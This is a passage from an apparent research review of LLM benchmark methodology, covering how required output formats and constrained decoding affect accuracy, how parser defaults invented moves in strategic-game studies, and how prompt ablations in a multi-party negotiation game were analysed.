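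Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when a child understands what another person believes but fails a theory-of-mind test because the question is confusing. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models for the same effect. In one comparison, models either had to write the answer to a number puzzle or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Models generally did worse on the more demanding version of a test, and the gap was larger for smaller models, clearly so in three of the four areas tested. Hu and Frank did not test JSON or tags, but if required formats have the same effect, a benchmark that uses one will exaggerate the difference between weak and strong models.

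### How software enforces a format

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first rules out every token that would break the format, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave token $t$ the probability $p(t)$, its new probability is

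$$p_C(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z} \text{ if } t \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

In the ferry game, the model has to write A1 or A2. Suppose it has written "A" and gives 50 percent to "2", 30 percent to "1" and 20 percent to tokens the parser can't read. Here $Z = 0.8$, so constrained decoding raises A2 to 62.5 percent and A1 to 37.5 percent. If the old quay is the better site, the chance of a good move goes up. But the ratio of A2 to A1 stays the same, so the model's judgment hasn't improved.

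In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If the reasoning is already complete and the format permits the correct answer, constrained decoding can't make that answer less likely, because each step of producing it divides its probability by some $Z$ that is never more than 1. But the proof covers only the final answer. A format that also applies to the reasoning may rule out good steps as well as bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that this could make the correct answer either more or less likely.

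### Separating the request from its enforcement

To find out where a loss occurs, researchers can test a model in free text, then ask for a format, then keep the same prompt and turn on constrained decoding. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{free} - \text{enforced} = (\text{free} - \text{requested}) + (\text{requested} - \text{enforced})$$

Lee and colleagues tested six open models on competition math, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, asking for output in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Most of this loss should reflect worse answers rather than parsing failures, because the researchers looked for an answer even when an output didn't parse. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent without making the answers more accurate.

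Requiring a format often made models write less. In 71 percent of about 110,000 pairs of answers, the one in the required format was shorter, typically by around 160 tokens. Models were most likely to go from a correct answer to a wrong one when the format made the output much shorter or much longer.

Four closed commercial models gave a different result. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points when asked for a format, but three newer models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did slightly better than in free text. Their largest gains were on logic puzzles, where the required reasoning field may have encouraged them to work through the clues in order. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on math when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

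Letting the open models reason first removed most of the loss. In one method, the model answered in free text and then converted its answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-call version and reduced it in two. Turning on the models' reasoning mode helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. The two-call results were often better than free text alone, for example by 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B on the science questions, so the second call probably did more than undo the damage from the format. It may also have corrected mistakes or made answers easier to extract.

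### When enforcement seems to be the problem

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. He tested three open models, with their reasoning modes off, on 200 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Free text (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) | Loss from enforcement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
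| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered all three scores, although Verma treats the gpt-oss figure as noisy. The evidence against enforcement therefore comes largely from one model. Verma recommends testing each model with the exact format and software it will use.

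Nguyen and colleagues found almost the reverse with the slightly older Llama 3 8B on problems from the same collection. It scored 42.1 percent when they asked for JSON and 71.8 percent when they enforced it. But they counted unreadable answers as wrong, and enforcement raised the share of readable answers from 58.7 to 99.9 percent. About 72 percent of the readable answers were correct in both cases, so enforcement seems to have made more answers readable without affecting how good they were.

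Enforcing the format could fix far fewer unreadable answers in Verma's test. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 80.5 percent when he only asked for JSON, so at most a fifth of its answers could have been unreadable. With enforcement, more of its answers must have been wrong or unfinished. A format that requires the answer before the reasoning, or leaves little room for working, could cause this even though a better-designed one would not.

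Prompt details matter a lot on the last-letter task. Nguyen and colleagues got 2 percent from Llama 3 8B with enforced JSON that included a reasoning field, and 71 percent when the model reasoned in free text and they enforced a format only for the final answer. Kurt got 77 percent from what appears to be the same model with enforced JSON and a reasoning field. His prompt included a worked example, while theirs did not, and the wording differed in other ways. Both tests used constrained decoding, so that alone can't explain the 75-point gap between their JSON scores.

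### Longer instructions and spare capacity

Instructions for a format are often long, and a long prompt may be harder to follow whatever it asks for. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controls for this with an information-matched prompt. His JSON instructions ask the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach, show and check each step, and give an answer. The control asks for the same things in ordinary prose. A third prompt just tells the model to think step by step. These are the results on 100 hard competition math problems, averaged over three runs:

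| Model | Short prompt (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer prose instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 28. Fan reports no parse failures, but his program took the last number in the text whenever it couldn't read the JSON, so some of the JSON may have been malformed. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 percent of Haiku's JSON answers, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0 percent in JSON, which is higher than its score in prose, although the prose runs apparently had the lower limit. Most of Haiku's loss therefore came from hitting the token limit.

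GPT-4o mini is a better example of a format weakening reasoning. None of its JSON answers reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score by only about two points. Yet it scored 19 points lower in JSON than with matching instructions in prose. Fan examined 25 problems that the model solved with the short prompt but not in JSON. It left out reasoning in eight, took a wrong approach in eight and made an arithmetic error in seven.

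GPT-4o mini's score also depended on the size of the format. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, it scored 58.3 percent, almost the same as the 59.0 percent it got with the short prompt in that experiment. Its score fell to 47.1 percent with structured steps and to 36.3 percent with the full format. When Fan forced the model to answer through a function call, a command meant for other software, it usually wrote no reasoning first and scored 10 percent.

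Fan concludes that formats hurt models that have little capacity to spare. Across several benchmarks, models that did worse on the other hard tasks tended to lose more in JSON. But Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the short prompt, so accuracy alone can't explain why the format hurt only Haiku. Fan points out that Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens for problems that Sonnet solved in 94. This fits the evidence about running out of space, but a lack of space doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which had plenty. "Capacity" seems to cover at least two different problems, and it would explain more if researchers could measure it before seeing which models a format hurts.

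Sonnet may be less resistant than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the full JSON test, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93, while its scores in the other conditions stayed about the same. He attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That is possible, but a general change would probably have affected the other conditions too.

The evidence that requiring a format hurts the strongest model's performance is also limited. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on AIME, a high-school math competition, when it had to use JSON. This is a net loss of seven problems out of 133, with a p-value of 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it starts the answer, it scored 94.7 percent in JSON.

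### Why the results differ

Differences in the tests explain much of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no points in Lee and colleagues' tests but lost 36 in Fan's. Lee and colleagues' format was little more than a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. Haiku also did well in Fan's tests when the format was that simple, scoring 90.3 percent.

Problem difficulty probably matters too. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B lost 9 points on competition math when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON, but gained 4 on grade-school math in Verma's test. If a problem is easy for a model, having to format the answer at the same time may not hurt its performance.

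Token limits can distort either side of a comparison. In an early run, Verma left Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on, and the limit cut off its long free-text answers. The model scored 27.2 percent on problems it normally solves about 90 percent of the time. A researcher who trusted that score would have concluded that JSON greatly improves reasoning.

### What to expect in a negotiation game

In the six-party game, the scratchpad comes first, so a model can reason in free text before it names a deal. This resembles the simple formats that lowered scores only a little in Fan's tests. But the model also has to keep its private reasoning out of the public message, put the deal in separate tags and usually add a secret plan. For a weaker model, this may be closer to the structured steps that lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 12 points. Much of the evidence from the two re-runs also comes from GPT-4o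 mini.

Like tag errors, a slight weakening of the reasoning on each turn could add up over a long game. The effect on final scores would be smaller, though, because the parties can recover from a bad proposal before the last turn.

Comparisons between models are the most vulnerable, because a format may hold back one model more than another. Comparisons within a model are safer. For example, GPT-4o mini used the same tags with partners and alone, so the format could have lowered both scores without creating a difference between them. The format could still have hidden a difference if the longer game made it harder to manage.

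Other negotiation games use stricter formats. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) requires a JSON object in every round. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) uses constrained decoding for offers in a game where players trade colored chips, and each output contains a rationale and the numbers of chips. Constrained decoding prevents malformed offers, but the order of the fields may matter as much. If the numbers come first, the rationale can't improve the offer. GPT-3.5 had this problem with JSON mode.

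The chess ablation described earlier is some evidence that format requirements weaken reasoning, since o4-mini did much better when it no longer had to request the board and the legal moves. But that change removed whole steps from the task and kept the move notation the same. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests the format more directly, though with approve-or-deny decisions instead of a game. Eight models made the decisions in JSON or free text, and emotional stories shifted them by an average of 0.5 points in JSON and 0.8 in free text, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each. This suggests that JSON doesn't make models much more or less easily swayed, but choosing between two decisions is far simpler than finding a deal that suits six parties.

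Researchers could run the six-party game with its usual tags and again in prose, with a second model copying out each deal without seeing the score sheets. Both versions would need the same instructions about what to consider and enough room to finish. If the true success rates were 80 and 61 percent, about 90 games per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they were 80 and 76 percent, it would take about 1,700 games per version. Another test would take less computation: save the conversations from finished games and ask the company's model for the final deal in each format. Because both formats would follow the same conversation, what the other parties said could not explain a difference.

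## When the scoring program invents the behaviour

Some benchmarks enter a parser default, the preset move mentioned earlier, when an answer is unreadable. On a question benchmark, the model usually loses one point and nothing else is affected. In a game, the opponent reacts to the default, and in the data it looks like a move the model chose.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe in detail how this problem damaged their own study, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. In the original version, seven models played 1,855 games designed to measure theory of mind. When the researchers later compared the recorded moves with the models' raw output, they found that the parser had supplied many of those moves. The corrected version withdraws or revises most of the main findings.

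### A game of bluffing

Strategic Claim is the game with the most defaults. In each of ten rounds, two players each receive a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim a number, which may be higher than the real one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it, so a player who sets it to 7 never challenges.

The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff earns 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the other player. For example, a player who holds a 2 and claims 5 against an honest 4 earns 3 points if nobody challenges. If the opponent's threshold is 5, the bluffer ends the round with 3 − 4 = −1.

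If a share $p$ of claims are bluffs, a challenge breaks even when $4p = 2(1 - p)$, which gives $p = 1/3$. In the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, exactly a third of claims are bluffs. In this equilibrium, players who hold a 1 or a 2 always bluff, and everyone else is honest. The study measures bluffing only among players who hold a 1, 2 or 3, and for them the equilibrium rate is two-thirds.

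### Answers that ran out of space

The models had to reply in JSON, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Some of them reason before they write a visible answer, and this hidden reasoning can count toward the limit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, warns that a model may reach the limit before it produces any visible text. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, about 24 times what the study allowed.

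In the bluffing game, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, almost always ran out of space and returned an empty reply. The parser recorded each empty reply as a claim of 1 and a challenge threshold of 5. These values filled 1,274 of Kimi's 1,280 rows, so Kimi appeared in the data as a player that almost never bluffed.

In the bluffing game, 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's rows were the program's defaults, but in the prisoner's dilemma 99 percent of its moves were its own. It probably reasoned for longer in the bluffing game. If so, the program was most likely to lose a model's answer in the games where the model reasoned longest.

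### Defecting by default

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Defecting therefore always earns a player more points in a single round, although over many rounds two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

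The parser recorded empty answers as defections, and 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 rows in this game were empty. Models that did answer cooperated between 85 and 99.5 percent of the time. Each time a player defects against a cooperating partner, it gets 5 points and the partner gets none. In the original ratings, Kimi came first in this game by 320 points.

The defaults also made Kimi look like the only rational player. The researchers estimated a rationality parameter $\lambda$ for each model, assuming that it chooses action $a$ with probability

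$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}}$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected payoff. A player with $\lambda = 0$ chooses at random, and a higher $\lambda$ means that it more often picks the action that pays best in that round. Kimi's estimate was 1.10, while all the others were close to zero because they cooperated. The original version suggested that sustaining cooperation may require the explicit reasoning of a model like Kimi. Even with genuine data, this would have been a strange conclusion, because a high $\lambda$ in this game comes from defecting.

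### A perfect bidder that said nothing

The study included an auction as a control, because bidding well in it doesn't require a model of the opponent's mind. Each of two players has a private value $v$ between 0 and 100 for an item and submits a sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the opponent always bids half its value, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/50$ and earns $(v - b) \cdot b/50$ on average. This average is highest at $b = v/2$, so bidding half is the equilibrium strategy.

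Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that 88.8 percent of Kimi's auction responses were unusable. The parser's default was an ideal bid, so the program scored each of these responses as one. A model could therefore look better by failing to give a usable answer, although a sensible default may have seemed fairer than a bad one.

Another fallback affected models that did answer. If the parser found no valid JSON, it could record the first number in the text as the bid. A model that wrote "With a value of 80, I bid 40" would then be recorded as bidding 80. This changed between 1 and 11 percent of the bids from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

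The original version reported almost no correlation between auction ratings and ratings in the other games, and cited this as evidence that those games measured more than general strategic skill. The researchers could not reproduce these correlations. The recorded data gave values between −0.41 and 0.36, but the data included so many default bids that the auction cannot serve as a control.

### False convergence

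The original version's main evidence for belief updating was that models approached a target bluff rate of 0.34 during the game. Their recorded rate fell from 0.52 in the first two rounds to 0.353 in the last two, within 4 percent of the target. The corrected data give a different picture:

| Rounds | Bluff rate in real answers | Rows with a real answer (%) | Recorded bluff rate |
|---|---|---|---|
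| 1–2 | 0.565 | 76 | 0.429 |
| 3–4 | 0.638 | 71 | 0.451 |
| 5–6 | 0.602 | 69 | 0.414 |
| 7–8 | 0.483 | 68 | 0.330 |
| 9–10 | 0.515 | 67 | 0.344 |

The recorded rate is the product of the two columns before it because the default never bluffs ($d = 0$ in the earlier formula). More than half of the fall in the recorded rate between the first and last rows comes from the growing share of empty answers. The rate in real answers rose, fell and rose again, ending below the equilibrium rate of two-thirds.

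The target of 0.34 was also wrong, because the researchers had derived it from payoffs that the program didn't use. It happens to be close to one-third, the true equilibrium's bluff rate over all six numbers, but the study compared 0.34 with the rate for players who hold a 1, 2 or 3. The original series from 0.52 to 0.353 also couldn't be reproduced from the data, with or without the defaults.

### Ratings and a correlation

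The defaults affected the scores of models that always answered, because some of their opponents did not. In the bluffing game, the program makes a silent player claim 1 and challenge every claim of 5 or 6. An honest opponent earns 1 point with a 1, 3 points with a 2, 3 or 4, and 5 points with a 5 or 6, because the challenge fails. That averages 3.3 points per round, compared with about 1.4 in equilibrium. Games against defaults inflated opponents' ratings by 43 to 176 points. A 176-point gain raises a player's predicted win rate against an otherwise equally rated opponent to about 73 percent.

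These ratings produced the original version's most striking result, a correlation of −0.95 between the bluffing game and a game of clues. In the clue game, one player describes one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident its partner will be in guessing the scene. The researchers took this as a sign that models that are good at empathy tend to be worse at adversarial reasoning.

They had tested this result by leaving out one model at a time, and the correlation stayed significant all seven times. But Kimi and GPT-5-mini had both been mostly silent in the bluffing game, so every subset still contained at least one of them. Both also ranked high in the clue game, where only 14 percent of the moves recorded for Kimi came from the model.

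With the invalid data removed, only four models have usable ratings in both games. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is −0.36, with a 95 percent interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 2/24, or 0.083, and even a perfect correlation would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A trade-off between these abilities may exist, but this experiment has too few models to detect it.

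### Checking every move

Pechon-Elkins and Chun built a validity mask to separate the models' moves from the parser's. It keeps a move only if the recorded action matches the one recoverable from the model's raw response. This excludes empty replies and readable replies that the program recorded incorrectly, such as the auction bids. The table gives the percentage of moves that passed. The word game, in which two players try to write the same word, is the fifth game in the study.

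| Model | Bluffing | Prisoner's dilemma | Clues | Word game | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 | 18.0 | did not play |
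| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.5 | 21.7 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 11.4 |

The researchers dropped a model from a game's ratings if fewer than half of its moves were valid. An average over all models would have hidden the problem, since four of the seven have almost perfect records outside the auction.

Masking the invented moves doesn't remove their effect on the other player. The prompt shows each player the history of the game, so a model that faced a silent opponent was responding to moves that nobody had chosen. The mask keeps that model's replies, but they may differ from what it would have done against an opponent that chose its own moves. The mask is also less reliable for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its output was often cut off, and the program recovered its actions from unfinished reasoning, where a number may be an option the model was still considering.

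In the word game, the parser even recorded false agreement. It showed the players converging on the word "word" in 62 games, which the researchers attribute to parsing errors. The original version concluded that leading models find this game trivial, and the clean data support that. In the 264 games where every move was readable, the players reached the same word 99.6 percent of the time.

Large differences in bluffing also remained after the correction, with rates from 11 percent for GPT-4o mini to 73 percent for Claude Haiku among the models that really answered. But the differences don't seem to come from models working out the best strategy. Haiku bluffed on 50 percent of its 1s, 82 percent of its 2s and 88 percent of its 3s, whereas the equilibrium strategy always bluffs with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3. For every model with reliable data, a single fixed bluff rate predicted new games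 at least as well as the game-theoretic models did.

### The same game in different words

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the prompt affected bluffing. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku each played ten games against themselves with the usual prompt and with two reworded ones. The original version reported that rewording eliminated bluffing, with Haiku's rate falling from 0.59 to 0.00. It concluded that models behave strategically or not depending on whether the prompt tells a story about claims and challenges.

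The zeros came from a bug that recorded missing data as no bluffing. In the corrected results, Haiku's bluffing rate stayed near 0.59 in every version of the prompt, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.08 to about 0.65 when the prompt was reworded. Each rate is based on roughly 100 decisions, so chance can't plausibly explain a 57-point rise. The rewording affected one of the two models, in the opposite direction from the original claim.

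Pechon-Elkins and Chun caution that the versions differ in several ways, so the test can't show which change made the difference. One version uses academic language. It replaces "claim" with "report", calls the challenge threshold a "verification threshold" and describes the mechanism of the game. The other removes the story and gives only the payoffs. The usual prompt also states that players may "bluff higher". A model that avoids anything called bluffing may report a higher number when the prompt doesn't describe this as deception.

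GPT-4o mini's low bluff rate in the main experiment is therefore hard to interpret as a strategic trait. With the new wording, its rate is close to the equilibrium rate of two-thirds, so a researcher who had started with that prompt might have concluded that the model's strategy was nearly perfect.

### Private text counted as leaked secrets

The six-party negotiation game has a similar fault. When a tag error exposes a model's private text, the benchmark counts any secret scores in it as leaks, as if the model had chosen to reveal them.

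Both re-runs measured this. García and colleagues recorded how often models made tag errors and, separately, how often GPT-4o mini judged that a message revealed confidential scores. These are the four models with frequent tag errors:

| Model | Turns with a tag error (%) | Turns judged to leak scores (%) | Turns with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 51.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
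| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 43.1 | 63.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5 | 31.5 | 22.7 |

Tag errors accompanied between 48 and 79 percent of the judged leaks, depending on the model, so they explain much of the leakage but not all of it. Judged leaks occurred without any tag error in about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's turns and 5.4 percent of Phi-4's. These leaks may be real failures to keep a secret or mistakes by the judge.

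The score-leak measure also misses some of the damage. Qwen 2.5 7B made tag errors on almost half of its turns, but the judge rarely flagged them because the exposed text seldom contained scores. The other parties could still have read its plans. However, García and colleagues count a missing DEAL tag as a tag error, and that alone doesn't expose anything private.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed the code so that it accepts answers with small tag errors. If it still can't find a public answer, it stops the game and leaves it out of the results. They compared both versions of the code on six models, with 20 games each:

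| Model | Leaks, original code (%) | Leaks, new code (%) | Passing deals, original code (%) | Passing deals, new code (%) | Games stopped, new code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.4 | 0.0 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.6 | 0.0 | 65 | 44 | 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.8 | 0.0 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.2 | 0.3 | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Ministral 8B | 7.1 | 0.0 | 25 | 22 | 10 |

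The fall in leaks is probably less complete than it looks. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues measured the remaining leaks by searching public answers for tag names such as "plan" and "scratchpad". A model that reveals its scores in a correctly formatted sentence would pass this check.

They write that agreement rates fell because the parties could no longer use each other's private information. That could be true for Qwen2.5 7B, but the rate rose for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. With 20 games or fewer in each version, any of these changes could be due to chance. The new percentages also leave out the stopped games. Llama 2 13B's 8 percent is one success in 12 finished games. If the 8 stopped games were included, its rate could be anywhere from 5 to 45 percent.

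### The wrong final deal

The original code also had a default for the most important move in the game, the company's final proposal. If that proposal was unreadable, the evaluation program used the company's last readable one instead. Suppose the ferry company offers the old quay, day sailings and a small payment, then demands the inner harbor on the last turn but forgets the required format. The program would score the abandoned offer and record a success.

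The $d$ in the earlier formula then becomes the success rate of the substituted deals. If Model A's earlier deals are as good as its readable final ones, its score rises from 0.48 to 0.80 and no longer reflects its formatting failures.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected this fault and say that it inflated final success rates, but they don't report by how much. The inflation should be small for models that keep to the format but could be large for weak ones, since their new code had to stop 40 percent of Llama 2 13B's games.

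García and colleagues found a parsing fault that lowered some scores. The evaluation program ignored the DEAL tags and searched the public answer directly. It often failed when a model described an option in words, such as "a loan of 200 dollars" instead of "A2". If a model did this on the last turn, the original code could have substituted an earlier deal, so the model could lose credit for a good final deal or gain credit for an old one.

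### Checks that would have caught the faults

The easiest check is to record whether each response is complete. When a model reaches its token limit, OpenAI's software marks the response as "incomplete" and gives the reason. Counting these flags by model and game after a short trial would have revealed the empty answers before the main experiment. The researchers could then have raised the limit to see whether Kimi could play. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty responses in later runs of the bluffing game.

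The program could also have enforced the game's rules. Players in the bluffing game may not claim less than their number, so the default claim of 1 was illegal for anyone holding a 2 or more. Claims below the player's number made up 25.9 percent of all rows, and almost all of these were defaults. The original analysis of $\lambda$ excluded these rows, which removed the clearest warning sign but kept the defaults from rounds in which the player held a 1.

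Missing answers need their own label in the data. If the program has to enter a move to keep the game going, it can mark that move as a default so that researchers can exclude it or calculate bounds. This would have prevented the false convergence and the zeros in the wording test, and kept Kimi's forced defections out of its rationality estimate.

The researchers could measure the effect of the defaults by running a program that always returns empty text through the whole benchmark, including the analysis. It would have bid perfectly in the auction and beaten almost every model in the prisoner's dilemma. For the negotiation game, the program would need to make one good offer and then return empty text on the last turn. If the benchmark recorded a success, it would be scoring the wrong deal.

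Testing for the leakage fault requires two messages. The first contains a harmless private note and has no ANSWER tags. The other parties should not receive the note, and the program should record a formatting error. The second has correct tags but states a secret score in plain words, which the program should count as a leak. The original code fails the first test, and a search for tag names fails the second.

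Some faults show up only when a person compares raw outputs with recorded moves. If the parser misreads 10 percent of a model's answers, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 1 percent, the same chance requires a sample of 299. For Kimi in the bluffing game, reading a single answer would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

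## Does telling a model to consider others' preferences change the result?

Even when a program records every move correctly, the score doesn't show how the model chose those moves. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to find out with an ablation. On each turn, the prompt in their negotiation game lists steps for the model to work through in private, including inferring what the other parties prefer. When they removed that step, fewer games ended in a passing deal, which they interpret as evidence that theory of mind matters for success. Both teams that re-ran the benchmark repeated the ablation and got much less consistent results.

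### Six prompts, two models

The full prompt has four steps that researchers can leave out. The model calculates its own score for each recent proposal, infers the others' preferences, lists three candidate deals and, after its public message, writes a plan for its next turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with GPT-4, and García and colleagues tried the same six with GPT-4o mini. The table gives the share of games that ended in a passing deal.

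| Steps in the prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 |
| All four | 15 | 70 |
| Own scores, preferences, plan | 45 | 70 |
| Own scores, preferences | 28 | 70 |
| Preferences, plan | 81 | 80 |
| Plan | 60 | 70 |

The last two rows differ only in the preferences step. Removing it lowered GPT-4's success rate by 21 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 10. García and colleagues played ten games with each prompt, so the 10-point drop is a single game. GPT-4 played about 20 games per prompt, and its result is compatible with anything from a 48-point loss to a 6-point gain.

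GPT-4's drop is probably also somewhat exaggerated, because 81 percent was the best of six noisy results, and the best is usually partly luck. If all six prompts had a true success rate of 60 percent and each was tested on 20 games, the highest observed rate would average about 74 percent.

The preferences step wasn't enough for a good result either. Four of GPT-4's prompts included it, and their success rates ranged from 15 to 81 percent. Leaving out the step about the model's own scores made a larger difference, raising success from 45 to 81 percent. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that, with all four steps, GPT-4 tended to pick deals from the history that gave it more points, and so made fewer concessions.

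They tested GPT-3.5 differently, starting from the prompt with all four steps and removing one at a time. Without the preferences step, its success rate fell from 20 percent to 0. The share of games in which the lead party ever proposed a passing deal fell from 33 percent to 1 percent, too large a drop to be due to chance. (A rate of 1 percent isn't possible with 20 games, so they either ran more games than they state or made an error.) But GPT-3.5's success rate also fell to 0 when they removed the planning step, which doesn't mention the other parties. Removing the preferences step also raised the share of its proposals that fell below its own minimum from 19 to 27 percent, so some of the loss may have come from worse arithmetic. GPT-3.5 seems to have needed a lot of guidance, only some of it about preferences.

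### What the prompt still says

The three teams didn't all remove the same words. García and colleagues removed the line "Think about the others' preferences" and a short reference back to it. The rest of the prompt still includes an instruction to make a proposal that balances the model's own score against accommodating others, along with six negotiation guidelines. Five of these concern the other parties: consider everyone's interests, accommodate their preferences, listen to them, empathize with their concerns and focus on common interests. The test therefore measures whether one more reminder helps a model that has already received several.

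The original study didn't publish its shortened prompts, so Carrasco Pollo and colleagues had to write their own. Their preferences step contains both the line about what others may prefer and the request for a balanced proposal likely to lead to agreement. Removing it takes away a request to compromise as well as a request to infer others' preferences, so either could explain a drop in success. The same doubt applies to the original result, since nobody outside the team can check which words it removed.

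Some models respond strongly to instructions about the other parties. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues told all six parties to be greedy, Qwen2.5 72B's success fell from 85 to 15 percent, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 55 to 50 percent. The greedy prompt changes a party's goal and also instructs it to put little weight on others' preferences, so it doesn't test inference alone. But it changes the prompt much more than deleting one of many similar instructions does.

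### All sixteen combinations

Removing a step from a single prompt shows its effect only in that prompt. A full factorial design tests every combination of steps, so researchers can see whether an effect holds when the rest of the prompt changes. Four steps, each present or absent, give 16 prompts. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran all 16 with two models, playing 20 games for each. This table pairs the prompts that differ only in the preferences step and shows the percentage of passing deals with and without it.

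| Other steps in the prompt | GPT-4o mini, with | GPT-4o mini, without | Qwen2.5 72B, with | Qwen2.5 72B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores, candidates, plan | 60 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Own scores, candidates | 55 | 35 | 95 | 85 |
| Own scores, plan | 60 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Own scores | 45 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Candidates, plan | 60 | 50 | 85 | 90 |
| Candidates | 60 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| Plan | 55 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
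| None | 25 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Average | 52.5 | 42.5 | 86.3 | 88.1 |

Neither model's success changed in the row with only a plan, although the matching comparison gave a 21-point drop for GPT-4 and a 10-point drop in García and colleagues' runs.

The average effect of the step is the mean of the eight results with it minus the mean of the eight without it. For GPT-4o mini, this is 52.5 − 42.5, a gain of 10 points. For Qwen, it is 86.3 − 88.1, a loss of about 2 points. Each average covers 160 games, so it is much more reliable than any single result in the table.

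It still isn't reliable enough to settle the question. The standard error of GPT-4o mini's difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{160} + \frac{0.425 \times 0.575}{160}} \approx 0.056$$

which gives a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 21. The ten-point gain is therefore within sampling error, though only just. It would be wrong to conclude that the instruction does nothing for GPT-4o mini. Detecting a true ten-point effect four times out of five would take about 390 games with the step and 390 without it. Qwen's interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 5, so a benefit as large as GPT-4's 21 points is very unlikely for that model.

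Any benefit from considering others' preferences should show more clearly in deals that satisfy all six parties, because a model can't reach them by always splitting the difference. GPT-4o mini reached 12 such deals in 160 games with the preferences step and 15 without it. Qwen reached 3 with it and 2 without.

### An effect that depends on the other steps

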